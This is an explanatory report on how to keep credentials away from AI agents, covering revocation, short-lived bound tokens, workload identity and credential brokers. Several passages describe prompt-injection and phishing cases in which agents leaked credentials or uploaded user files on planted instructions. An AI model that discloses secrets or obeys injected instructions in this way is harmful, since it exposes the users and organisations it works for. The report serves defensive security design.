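If a credential is already public, the operator should revoke it first and accept that something may break, because the Stony Brook decoys suggest that someone may try it within a minute. This is hard to do without preparation, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) discovered in May 2026. A contractor had copied administrator keys into a personal GitHub repository, which was public for almost six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that nine automated warnings went unanswered, and that the agency took more than 48 hours to invalidate the AWS keys after a reporter contacted it.

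CISA attributes the delay to the complexity of its systems and their connections to its partners' systems, and admits that it had no written plan for this kind of leak. It replaced the credentials in the repository and all others in the environments that the contractor administered, which was sensible because an administrator's key can reveal other credentials. CISA found no sign in its logs that the leaked keys were used outside its own systems.

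### Why deleting or rotating a key is not enough

CISA took the repository offline quickly, but the keys still worked. A key works for as long as the service that issued it accepts it, so deleting a file that contains the key doesn't disable it. Deletion also leaves any copies in the repository's history, on other people's machines or in datasets for training AI models. Truffle Security had seen 43% of the leaked AWS keys in its data more than once across such places. GitGuardian found that some credentials in exposed Docker image collections still worked after the owners closed off public access.

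GitHub tries to prevent new leaks by blocking commits that contain recognizable secrets. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which the recognized types reach public code. But 51.8% of the live credentials in the study were types that the default settings don't block. Blocking also doesn't help with keys that are already public, which in this study had been exposed for a median of 784 days. The study tested credentials from 224 million repositories and counted only those that still worked, so despite its title it can't show how often owners revoke leaked keys.

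Rotation means periodically replacing a key with a new one. If the operator revokes the old key, copies of it stop working, but the new key is still a standing credential. Suppose a company rotates a key every 90 days and writes each new one into the same configuration file. A thief who copies the key at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. An agent that can read the file always has a working key, because it can read each new one.

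Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* recommends rotating keys after events such as a new deployment or suspicious activity, instead of on a fixed schedule. This could shorten the thief's 45 days considerably, but it would make no difference to the agent, which could read each new key from the file. To end the agent's access, the company has to revoke the key and stop putting new ones in the file, so the program that relies on the key needs another way to get access.

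## Issuing short-lived credentials for one task

A program that no longer keeps a key in a file still has to prove that its requests are allowed. One solution is to issue it a credential when a task begins and let that credential expire soon afterwards. Suppose an accountant, Dana, asks an AI agent to compare last year's invoices with her company's orders. The job takes about four hours, and the agent has to read the invoice database. Its process, meaning the running copy of its program, starts without any password, key or token and gets access in six steps:

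1. The platform that runs the process confirms what it is and where it is running. Security engineers call this attestation.
2. The process receives a workload identity, which proves what it is but does not open the database.
3. It asks a token issuer for access to the invoices so that it can do Dana's task.
4. The issuer checks the request against the company's policy and returns a token.
5. The database checks the token every time the agent sends a request.
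6. The token expires, and the database rejects it from then on.

Most of the technology for issuing short-lived credentials for each task is ready, but few organizations seem to use it for agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% give agents independent identities.

### The problem of the first secret

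A company can move its keys from files into a secret store, but a program then needs a credential to open the store. If that credential is in another store, the program needs another credential to open that one. Eventually somebody has to put a first secret on the machine, where an agent that can read files may find it.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for identifying programs without such a secret. SPIRE is software that implements it. As SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains, SPIRE relies on facts about a program that something other than the program can confirm. A central server issues the identities, and a helper on each machine hands them to the programs running there. (SPIRE calls this helper an agent, though it has nothing to do with AI.)

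The server first checks the machine's identity. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the helper sends the server an AWS document that identifies the machine, and the server checks with AWS that the document is valid. The server then gives the helper its own identity and a list of the programs the helper may identify. An administrator writes the list's entries in advance. Each entry pairs a program's name with properties such as the user account it runs under or its file location.

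The agent's process can request an identity without presenting anything. The helper uses the operating system to identify the process making the request, looks up its properties and compares them with the list. If they match, the process receives a private key and a certificate that links the key to the program's name. It can then prove that name to other systems by signing messages with the key. The certificate soon expires, and the process gets the next one in the same way.

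Nobody has to leave a secret on the machine, but the company now depends on AWS to identify machines correctly and on the operating system to report processes correctly. An intruder who controls the operating system could probably claim the identity of any program on that machine's list. The server sends each helper only the entries for its own machine, which should limit the damage.

The administrator's entries also have to be specific. If an entry lists only a user account, every program running under that account can get the identity, including any program the agent starts. The agent should therefore have its own account.

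SPIRE can use a join token for machines that no platform can identify. The token is a shared secret that expires as soon as the machine uses it. The machine still needs this initial secret, but a copy found later is useless.

More fundamentally, Otsuka and colleagues point out that workload identity shows that a trusted process is making the request, but not what the process will do next. An agent that has just read a malicious email is still the same program running under the same account, so it passes every identity check.

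### Requesting a token

The process can now ask for access to the invoices using token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) standardized this extension of OAuth in 2020. The process sends the issuer one token that represents Dana and another that represents itself, and names the service and scope it wants. The issuer validates both tokens, decides whether the agent may have that access on Dana's behalf, and returns either a new token or an error.

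Dana's token comes from an earlier step in which she logs in with the issuer and approves the agent's access, so the agent never handles her password. The token can also name the program that may act for her, so the issuer can refuse any other program that presents it.

If the process sends only Dana's token, the new token identifies only Dana, and the database cannot tell the agent from her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and it creates the record-keeping problem that NIST warns about. They call it delegation when the process sends both tokens, which lets the new token identify both Dana and the agent.

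The issued token is a short list of fields with the issuer's signature attached. For Dana's task, it might contain these:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | company-token-service | The service that issued and signed the token |
| sub (subject) | dana | The person whose access the agent is using |
| act (actor) | invoice-agent | The agent acting for her |
| aud (audience) | invoice-database | The only service that should accept the token |
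| scope | invoices:read | Permission to read invoices but not to change them |
| iat (issued at) | 1793610000 | 9:00 a.m. UTC on November 2, 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| exp (expiry) | 1793610900 | 9:15 a.m., when the token stops working |
| cnf (confirmation) | jkt: 0ZcOCORZ… | A fingerprint of the agent's public key, which ties the token to that key |

The database checks the token's signature with the issuer's public key. If the agent changes "read" to "write" in the token, the signature no longer matches. The database also checks that it is the named audience, that the token has not expired, that the scope covers the request and that the sender has the right key.

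All of this depends on keeping the issuer's private signing key secret, because anyone who copies it can create a token for any person, scope and lifetime. (A stolen signing key played a part in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.) The database also relies on the issuer to apply the company's policy correctly, and the issuer relies on SPIRE to identify the agent and on the company's login system to identify Dana. Dana relies on the agent to do the job she gave it, and none of these checks can confirm that it does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly notes that an agent may have a valid token but no authority from a person for a particular request.

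An operator can easily make two mistakes with token exchange. One is to request too much at once. If a request lists several services and several scopes, the token permits every scope at every service. Suppose Dana's agent also has to write a report to the company's document store. If the agent requests "read" and "write" for both systems together, it can also change invoices. Making a separate request for each system avoids this.

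The other mistake is to let a program exchange tokens without proving its own identity. The standard allows this, but warns that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others. In the reach calculation, the exchange is an action that reveals new credentials, so a token that looks narrow may give much wider access.

### Binding a token to a key

Without the cnf field, the example would be a bearer token. The other fields name the agent and describe what the token permits, but they don't help the database verify who is sending it. If the agent wrote the token into a log, anyone who read the log could send it from another computer, and the database would accept it until 9:15. The signature wouldn't prevent this, since a copy would have the same valid signature.

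A program has to show its token to every service it uses, so a compromised service could try the token on other services. Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe this risk in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449). The audience field is meant to prevent it, but they report that many organizations find audience limits too cumbersome.

One defense against stolen tokens, which became a standard in 2023, is to bind each token to a pair of keys. The agent's process keeps the private key, and others use the public key to check its signatures. When the process requests a token, it signs a proof that it has the private key, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The process then signs a new proof for every request it sends to the database. Each proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.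 The database checks that the key used for the proof matches the fingerprint in the token, so a thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof.

A thief who also copies a proof can at most send the same type of request to the same address for a short time. The database can prevent this by rejecting any proof whose identifier it has already received. This check is worth doing because a thief could otherwise change the content of the request, which the proof does not cover.

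Campbell, Bradley and colleagues' *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705) binds the token to a certificate instead. TLS encrypts most internet connections. Usually only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the program connecting to it does too. The token contains a fingerprint of that program's certificate, and the service must reject the token from any program that connects with a different certificate.

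Mutual TLS fits well with SPIFFE because the agent already has a certificate. However, the token works only with the certificate the agent had when it requested the token, so the agent needs a new token whenever SPIRE replaces the certificate. In the draft standard *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) also note that companies often put other systems between a program and a service. These systems may end the agent's connection and open a new one, in which case the database never receives the agent's certificate. A DPoP proof can pass through them because it is part of the request.

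Both methods work only if the service checks the binding. Fett and colleagues expect that a service that does not support DPoP would accept a bound token as an ordinary bearer token. An operator can test for this by sending the token without a proof, which the service should reject.

Binding would probably have stopped the outsider who used METR's API key for three weeks, as long as the agent could not also reveal the private key. If the agent can read the file containing the private key, someone who tricks the agent can get both. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping the private key in hardware that signs requests without releasing it, though their draft does not require this.

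Binding doesn't help when somebody has misled the agent itself. If an invoice contains planted instructions and Dana's agent follows them, its process signs the resulting requests like any others. Fett and colleagues describe the same problem in web browsers, where malicious code on a page can use the page's key. They conclude that keeping the malicious code out is most likely the only feasible defense at that level, and leave the problem outside their standard. They do address a related attack, in which the code signs proofs with future dates and sends them elsewhere for later use. A service can block these proofs by requiring each one to include a recent value that nobody could have predicted.

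### Choosing a lifetime

Dana's job takes four hours, but her agent's token lasts fifteen minutes. The company could simply issue a four-hour token. However, if the job failed after twenty minutes, the token would keep working for another three hours and forty minutes. With shorter tokens the agent has to renew, and it has to do so a little early in case the issuer is briefly unavailable. The table assumes that it renews when 80% of each token's lifetime has passed:

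| Lifetime | Tokens needed for four hours | Longest a stolen bearer token works | Longest issuer outage the job is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 | 4 hours | Any length, once the job has started |
| 1 hour | 5 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 20 | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 minute | 300 | 1 minute | 12 seconds |

In one example, Jones and colleagues use a one-minute token for a single request to another service. In a four-hour job, tokens that short would make the agent very sensitive to small faults at the issuer. They would not reliably stop a fast thief either, since somebody tried the exposed AWS keys in the Stony Brook experiment after a median of 51 seconds. Fifteen minutes seems a reasonable compromise for Dana's task, especially if the token is bound to a key.

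A short lifetime is much less useful if the issuer renews tokens automatically, because the right to renew is in effect a standing credential. If presenting the current token is the only condition for getting a new one, an agent can keep its access for a year by collecting about 35,000 fifteen-minute tokens. A thief who copies one bearer token before it expires can do the same.

A refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program uses to get new access tokens, creates the same problem. In one of Fett and colleagues' examples, the issuer returns an access token that lasts about 45 minutes and, in the same response, a refresh token with no stated expiry. If a program saves both in one file, anyone who can read the file can keep getting access after the access token expires. Binding the refresh token to a key makes it useless to most thieves, but the agent has the key and can keep renewing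 its access.

Jones and colleagues say that issuers will typically not provide a refresh token when a program exchanges one temporary credential for another. They make an exception for programs that need access after the original credential has expired, for instance because the user has gone offline. Many agents work this way, so an operator may be tempted to allow refresh tokens routinely.

Token exchange can also extend access by accident. In another of their examples, a program exchanges a token that has about ten minutes left for one that lasts an hour. If the issuer accepts the new token for another exchange, the program can repeat this indefinitely. The issuer can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from.

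To make renewal safe, the issuer has to decide each time whether the agent should still have access. For Dana's job, it could check that the task is still open, that Dana still has access to the invoices, and that the total time is still within a limit of, say, five hours. Kasselman and colleagues also treat each renewal as a chance to recheck the agent's software and surroundings, and to refuse the next credential or shorten its lifetime if something has changed.

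The issuer must check each request against a record of open tasks that the agent can't change. Otherwise, the agent could invent a task to get more access. This check also makes workload identity safer. A process can request a new certificate from SPIRE at any time, so its identity lasts as long as the process does. That is acceptable if the identity grants no access until the issuer has matched it to a task in the record.

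Asking Dana for one approval at the start, with a firm limit on total time, is more realistic than asking her to approve every renewal. Approving each one would be stricter, but she would have to respond 19 times in four hours and would probably stop reading the requests. Kasselman and colleagues add that clicking "allow" inside the agent's own program should not count as authorization. The issuer has to confirm the approval directly with Dana, for example through a message to her phone.

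If an agent goes wrong halfway through a task, even careful renewal checks do not end its access. The task is still open, Dana still works there, and the software has not changed, so the issuer will keep renewing the credential until the job ends unless someone reports a problem.

### Revoking access before it expires

Suppose somebody reports a problem at 9:05, when the agent's token has ten minutes left. The issuer can refuse to renew the token, but the database may continue to accept it until 9:15. The token is self-contained, so the database can check it without contacting the issuer. This check is fast and works during an outage, but it doesn't detect that the token has been revoked.

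Alternatively, the issuer can give the agent a token that is a random string. The database then has to check with the issuer whether the token is still active and what it permits, a step known in OAuth as introspection. A revocation takes effect at the next request, but the extra check slows every request, and the database can't check tokens if the issuer is unavailable. Many operators would have the database cache each response, but caching for five minutes can delay a revocation by up to five minutes.

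The issuer can also notify services of changes such as a revoked session, a disabled user or a suspected theft. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending these notices. A service that receives one must stop accepting the token "without undue delay", but the draft doesn't set a maximum time. Services don't have to subscribe, and if the invoice database hasn't, or the notice gets lost, the token works until it expires.

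A heartbeat-bound credential would reverse this, because it would remain valid only while a regular signal, the heartbeat, kept arriving. If the database expected a signal every ten seconds and stopped accepting the token after thirty seconds of silence, a revocation would take effect within about thirty seconds at most. If several signals in a row got lost, the agent would lose its access. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that access should be absent by default, but a network fault of about half a minute could interrupt Dana's job.

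Measured delays suggest that expiry can end access as quickly as revocation. Deleted Google API keys kept working for eight to 23 minutes in Aikido's trials, and some tokens can last up to an hour after a Railway customer withdraws an application's access. A fifteen-minute token stops working within fifteen minutes once the issuer refuses to renew it, and nobody has to notify the database. None of these methods is fast enough to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

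Operators also need to know which tokens a revocation covers. Jones and colleagues explain that token exchange does not closely link the new token to the old one. Revoking Dana's login therefore doesn't necessarily revoke the token the agent got with it. An issuer can be set up to pass revocations on, but the standard does not require this.

The identity company Okta and several others are working on a common set of rules, called IPSIE, that could help. According to ITmedia's *今の認証セキュリティでAIエージェントの普及を支えられるか*, a Japanese trade article, if someone took over an employee's account, an agent acting for that employee would immediately lose access to all the company's online services under these rules. Every service would have to support the rules, and access probably wouldn't end immediately at any service that checks self-contained tokens by itself.

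### Where the standards stand

A company can build most of Dana's example from finished standards. Token exchange and certificate-bound tokens date from 2020, and DPoP dates from 2023. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production but OAuth as only a partial solution for agents, because it works well when one person gives access to one agent but not when agents pass access along a chain.

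The main attempt to combine these standards for agents is the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's AWS and Okta. It requires every agent to have a unique identifier and credentials that expire, and calls static API keys unsuitable for agents. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so the surrounding program has to handle them. The draft does not cover how to turn a task into a list of permissions.

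The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. Its third revision appeared in July 2026. According to the draft's status page, the IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) had adopted it by September 9 and replaced it with the group's own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, but its content can still change.

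The group's other work is behind schedule. The group had planned to submit its token format for approval by March 2025, according to *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*. In July 2026, members still hoped to finish the draft on workload credentials before their November meeting, according to IETF minutes. They had done little recent work on a related method for proving possession of a key. API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, reported around September that none of the group's documents had become a published standard.

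Other proposals are multiplying. At a June meeting of the IETF's OAuth group, participant George Fletcher had used Claude to find 32 drafts about agents and delegation from the previous six months, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). He called the number overwhelming and asked how the group should decide which to pursue.

The proposals also differ on where a token should name the agent. Token exchange uses the act field, while Kasselman and colleagues use client_id, which identifies the application that requested the token. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that the two fields record separate facts and that a token should include both. A database that looks for the agent in the wrong field may record that only Dana was involved.

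Companies are already adopting Cross App Access, a newer method. An employee's agent asks the company's login system for access to another application, so the company can apply its policy and keep a record. ITmedia describes the tokens issued this way as short-lived and specific to one task. SC Media's *No more blind trust*, which relies on an Okta employee's account, reports 25 early adopters and says that MCP now includes the method as an official extension.

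NIST published ten principles for agents' identities on October 27, 2026. They call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not meet all ten. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said at a conference this autumn that standards are normally much more mature when the agency begins a project of this kind. Most respondents to NIST want to extend existing standards instead of replacing them.

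## Keeping credentials out of the agent's hands

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it, but the agent still holds the token and can give it away. Many services don't issue short-lived tokens. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or similar long-lived tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. For both reasons, an operator may prefer to have a separate program hold the credential and use it on the agent's behalf.

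### Why agents are poor at keeping secrets

An ordinary program sends a password only where its developer programmed it to. A language model writes each reply from its context, the text it is working with. A password in the context can therefore end up in anything the agent writes, such as a chat message, a web form or a log entry. Instructing the agent not to do this doesn't reliably prevent it, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

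In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, at the identity company Okta. They asked an agent to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. In the email address field, the agent entered every credential it had stored, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub token, though nobody had asked for them. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence of how often a leading model would do this.

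Better models leaked credentials too, though usually after some persuasion. After a restart wiped its memory of displaying a token, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the testers a screenshot that showed it. Another agent supplied a refresh token for a test Gmail account, then immediately warned that the user should revoke it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher phished an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included routine steps along with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's built-in defenses had nothing unusual to detect.

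The theft of METR's API key, mentioned earlier, shows how expensive a single disclosure can be. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine that was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw in the dashboard, which the researcher had built with AI, silently turned off the login and left the machine open to the internet for several days. Someone found the machine and got the key by asking an agent for it. Over the next three weeks, the intruder used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model developer had given METR for free.

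METR says it was slow to notice the theft because its evaluations often involve heavy usage and strange errors. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill revealed the theft, and METR could not set a spending limit on this type of key. But it helped that the key covered only public models, and METR believes the intruder obtained no sensitive information.

NVIDIA's AI red team, which tests systems by attacking them, found similar weaknesses in many of the agents it assessed over six months. Most of these agents were connected to a company chat system. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists tokens in repositories, configuration files, command histories and environment variables among the weaknesses. Developers often put secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk. That is reasonable when only their own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can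 run commands can print the secrets.

NVIDIA's testers could often get credentials through the chat, even where network rules stopped the agent from sending data anywhere else. They posed as administrators or led the agent toward the secret over several messages. Agents that answered only authorized users were much harder to test. NVIDIA concludes that operators should keep secrets out of both the agent's context and the environment where it runs. It gives no counts, so its findings can't show how common each weakness is.

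### How a credential broker works

A broker can hold the credential and make the authenticated request itself:

1. The agent sends the broker a request that contains no secret, or a placeholder where the secret would go.
2. The broker identifies the agent, for example by its workload identity or by a token for the current session.
3. The broker checks whether this agent may take this action at this destination.
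4. If so, it attaches the credential and forwards the request.
5. It removes any secrets from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

Most of the protection against misuse comes from the third step. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker that first gives the agent a handle, which refers to one approved kind of action and works only in the current session. The broker rejects copied requests, much as a service can with DPoP proofs. It also checks that the handle has not expired and that the agent has not used up its quota.

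For a web request, the broker then checks the request's type, address, size and contents against what the handle allows. It rejects any authorization the agent supplies. An ordinary proxy would forward requests much more freely, and Jin and colleagues point out that the agent could then redirect them or change what they do. For remote logins, the broker runs an approved command on the other machine, so the agent never gets a connection it could use for something else.

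Jin and colleagues ran scripted tests in which prompts tried to make the agent reveal an API key. The key leaked every time in two setups that gave it directly to the agent, and never with CapSeal. Prompts that tried to make the agent use a credential for something forbidden failed in every setup, even without the broker, so the test can't show whether CapSeal prevents misuse. Their reported confidence intervals imply about 100 trials per scenario. CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request, although both the broker and the test service were local.

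*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a broker that the researchers' employer, Corvic, already runs in production. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no key. The researchers found no key in the environment variables or the usual file locations, and none reached three outside services that echo what they receive. All 16 security checks gave the expected result. But the researchers did not test redirects or a malicious service on the approved list, and a search for recognizable key formats can miss keys in unusual formats.

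They also rated eight threats before and after adding the broker, by judgment rather than measurement. The score for secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but the score for connections with too much access fell only from 20 to 15. If the broker attaches a key that can delete records, the agent can still delete them unless the broker checks the action as well as the destination.

### A service that accepts only a static key

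Some of the invoices that Dana's agent is checking include delivery charges, which it has to look up with a courier company. The courier accepts only a static key, and that key can also book and cancel deliveries. Dana's company keeps it in a broker with three rules: the key may go only to the courier's address, the agent may only read deliveries, and it may read at most 500 of them for this task. One lookup then works like this:

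1. The agent's process has a variable for the courier's key, but its value is a placeholder. The process sends the broker a request to read delivery 4417, with the placeholder where the key would normally go.
2. The broker checks the process's SPIFFE certificate and matches it to the invoice agent and Dana's open task.
3. It confirms that the address is the courier's, that the request only reads a delivery, and that the agent has used just 212 of its 500 lookups.
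4. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
5. The courier accepts the key and returns the details of the delivery. The broker checks the reply for copies of the key, finds none and passes it on.

If a planted instruction leads the agent to cancel delivery 4417, the broker refuses at the third step, although the courier would have accepted the key. The broker therefore gives the key a narrower scope than the courier offers. If the agent sends the placeholder to another website, that site receives a useless string. But the agent can still read hundreds of deliveries it doesn't need for the invoices, and each may contain a customer's address.

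A broker could have protected PocketOS in the same way, by forwarding requests about domains and blocking all deletions. The agent found the token in a file, so the broker would have needed to hold the only copy. It would also have needed to interpret requests to Railway. Some services receive every kind of request at one address, so a broker has to read each request's contents to tell a domain change from a deletion.

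Several products already use placeholders. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a placeholder in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs, and attaches the real key as an approved request leaves. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar proxy. OpenClaw also has one, but it is off by default. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* explains that an administrator must list the exact hosts that may receive each key, and that the proxy checks again if a service redirects the request. But the proxy authorizes only the host, so OpenClaw's rules alone would not have stopped Dana's agent from canceling the delivery.

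The broker also has to put the key where the service requires it. In Kenney and colleagues' tests, one connection failed because Corvic's broker put the key in a header (information sent along with a request), while the service required it in the address. No key leaked, but a failure like this becomes a security risk if an engineer in a hurry responds by pasting the key somewhere the agent can read it.

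A broker would have protected METR only partly, because the intruder had also set up lasting access to the researcher's machine and could have sent requests through the broker from there. But METR could have stopped those requests by shutting the machine down, which would not have stopped requests made with a copied key. The broker could also have counted requests and enforced the spending limit that the key lacked.

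### What a compromised agent can still do

A proxy of the kind Dana's company uses is one of four main ways to keep a secret from an agent. The others are to inject the secret into a process when it runs, to have a wallet sign for the agent, and to keep a key in hardware:

| Design | Can a compromised agent copy the secret? | What it can do without copying it | Works with a static key? | Evidence so far |
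|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection at run time | Yes, if it can inspect or change the process that receives the secret | Use whatever access the process has | Yes | A vendor's demonstration |
| Proxy | Only if a service or the proxy reveals it | Send any request the proxy permits | Yes | Two small tests |
| Wallet | No, if the wallet is properly isolated | Ask for any proof the wallet's policy permits | No | A worked example |
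| Hardware-held key | No | Ask for any signature the owner has authorized | No | The designer's judgment |

Injection gives the weakest protection against a compromised agent. Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* describes how 1Password supplies secrets to programs that OpenAI's coding agent Codex is working on. After the user approves, 1Password gives the secret to a running process without writing it to disk, and the process has it only for that run or session. In the company's demonstration, Codex builds an online bookstore whose code contains a placeholder for the key to a payment service. This keeps the key out of the model's context, but Codex writes the program that receives it, so someone who misled Codex could get it to write code that prints the key or sends it elsewhere.

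With a proxy, the agent's code never receives the key. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents that runs the proxy in a separate container beside each agent. Someone who takes over the agent gets access only to the proxy's interface, which limits the number, size and destination of requests.

A credential wallet signs statements with a key that the agent never receives. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of a trip to Paris. The user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and that agent allows a second agent to reserve flights for up to $1,500 but not to pay for them. If the airline needs proof of the user's membership or budget, the agent asks the wallet to provide it. Ideally, the wallet sends the proof directly to the airline and reports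 to the agent only whether the check passed, so that the proof stays out of the model's context.

A compromised flight agent could still reserve the wrong seats. It could also gradually disclose a lot about the user by requesting one proof after another. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore recommend rate-limiting requests and asking the user to approve each proof. Their paper is a proposal and reports no measurements. The airline would also have to accept this kind of proof, so the approach wouldn't work with a service that supports only static keys.

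*Agent Authenticator* puts a separate key for each service in a security chip, which can sign with the key but never releases it. The software that runs the agent takes the destination from the actual network connection, so the model can't get a signature for one service by claiming to contact another. A person signs a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions and states when it expires. That person must also approve each high-risk action on their own device, such as a phone.

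The agent can get a signature, without further approval, for anything the mandate permits. Malicious programs on the same computer can't copy the key, but they may be able to use it, because most desktop operating systems can't prove to the chip which process is making the request. In the paper's judgment, the design would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two, but nobody has built a full version to test. In one of the three, malicious software packages stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The design would have stopped this only if those machines had no ordinary keys left, so nearly every service the developers used would have had to support it. For services that don't support it, the paper proposes a broker instead.

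If a service accepts only static keys, the operator must therefore choose between injection and a proxy, and a proxy is clearly safer. The choice is closer when the service can issue short-lived tokens. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026) prefers a broker that issues such a token and lets the agent contact the service directly, because a proxy slows every request and stops them all if it fails. The agent then holds a real credential for a minute or so, which is acceptable if the token is narrow in scope and bound to a key. A proxy seems worth the extra delay when the access could do serious harm within a minute.

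### How brokers fail

A broker that attaches a credential to every request it receives is a confused deputy. An over-privileged broker played a part in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority instead of removing it. He recommends a separate identity for each agent, minimal permissions and a list of approved destinations.

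Restricting an agent to a list of approved destinations is not enough by itself, as Anthropic learned from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork's proxy allowed all requests to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to function. So a malicious file could give the agent an attacker's API key and instructions to use it, and the agent would upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting every request to its API that doesn't carry the token issued for that session.

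Issuing tokens one at a time has a similar weakness. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes an agent that reads server measurements, queries a database, creates tickets and messages staff. An intruder who took over the agent during the first step would find only a token for reading measurements, valid for less than a minute. Hartman concludes that the intruder couldn't reach the other three services because their credentials don't exist yet. But the compromised agent can request them from the broker, and Hartman's design approves low-risk requests automatically. The broker therefore has to check each request against the current task, like the token issuer in Dana's example.

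Many operators put one shared credential behind the broker because it is easy to set up. But nobody can then tell from the service's logs which agent made a request, and revoking the credential cuts off all the agents at once. Where possible, each agent should have its own credential at the service, and Kenney and colleagues also advise separate ones for reading and writing. If a service issues only one key per customer, as a courier might, the broker has to record the agent and task behind each request and be able to block one agent without changing the key.

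Thakker also warns that putting a secret in a store on the agent's own machine only moves it. CapSeal runs on the same machine as the agent and depends on the operating system to keep them apart, so Jin and colleagues exclude an attacker with full control of the machine from their threat model. In an early version of its Managed Agents service, Anthropic ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to get the tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

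Anthropic moved the credentials to a store outside the sandbox. It had considered narrowing the tokens instead, but that would have relied on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with limited access, and its models keep improving. Claude now reaches outside tools through a proxy, which takes a token for the session and fetches the matching credential. On a personal computer, where the broker and agent may have to share a machine, a virtual machine can separate them. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine and keeps the user's credentials outside it.

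Error messages can reveal a secret that the broker has otherwise protected. A service may repeat the whole request, including the key, when it reports a problem. OpenClaw acknowledges that its proxy can't prevent an approved service from sending a credential back. The broker should therefore remove secrets from every reply, including errors, and from its own logs. A search for the exact key will miss a copy that the service has encoded differently, so the broker should also search for common encodings, or return only the fields the agent needs.

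A broker's refusals can also help an attacker, because a compromised agent can work out the rules by trial and error if the reasons given vary. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore recommend the same message for every refusal. OpenClaw's refusals instead name the secret and the exact command that would permit the destination. This is convenient for an administrator, but the agent must not be able to run that command. A broker can give the agent a uniform refusal and record the reason in a log that only administrators can read.

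When a proxy goes down, the agent immediately loses access to every service behind it, whereas tokens an issuer has already supplied keep working until they expire. Hartman's draft denies new access if the secret store, the audit log or the policy checker is unavailable. If only the human approval service fails, low-risk requests can continue. Running a second copy of the broker reduces outages, but staff may still respond to one by giving the agent a permanent key. Hartman tries to prevent this with an emergency procedure that requires two people, leaves a record and expires after 30 minutes by default.

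Finally, a broker collects many secrets in one place. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to AI providers and holds the keys for them, works much like a broker. In March 2026, attackers added code to its packages that stole credentials from machines running the affected versions. Hartman presents the attack as a reason to use a broker, but it is equally a reason to be cautious about using one. He cites estimates that the wider campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

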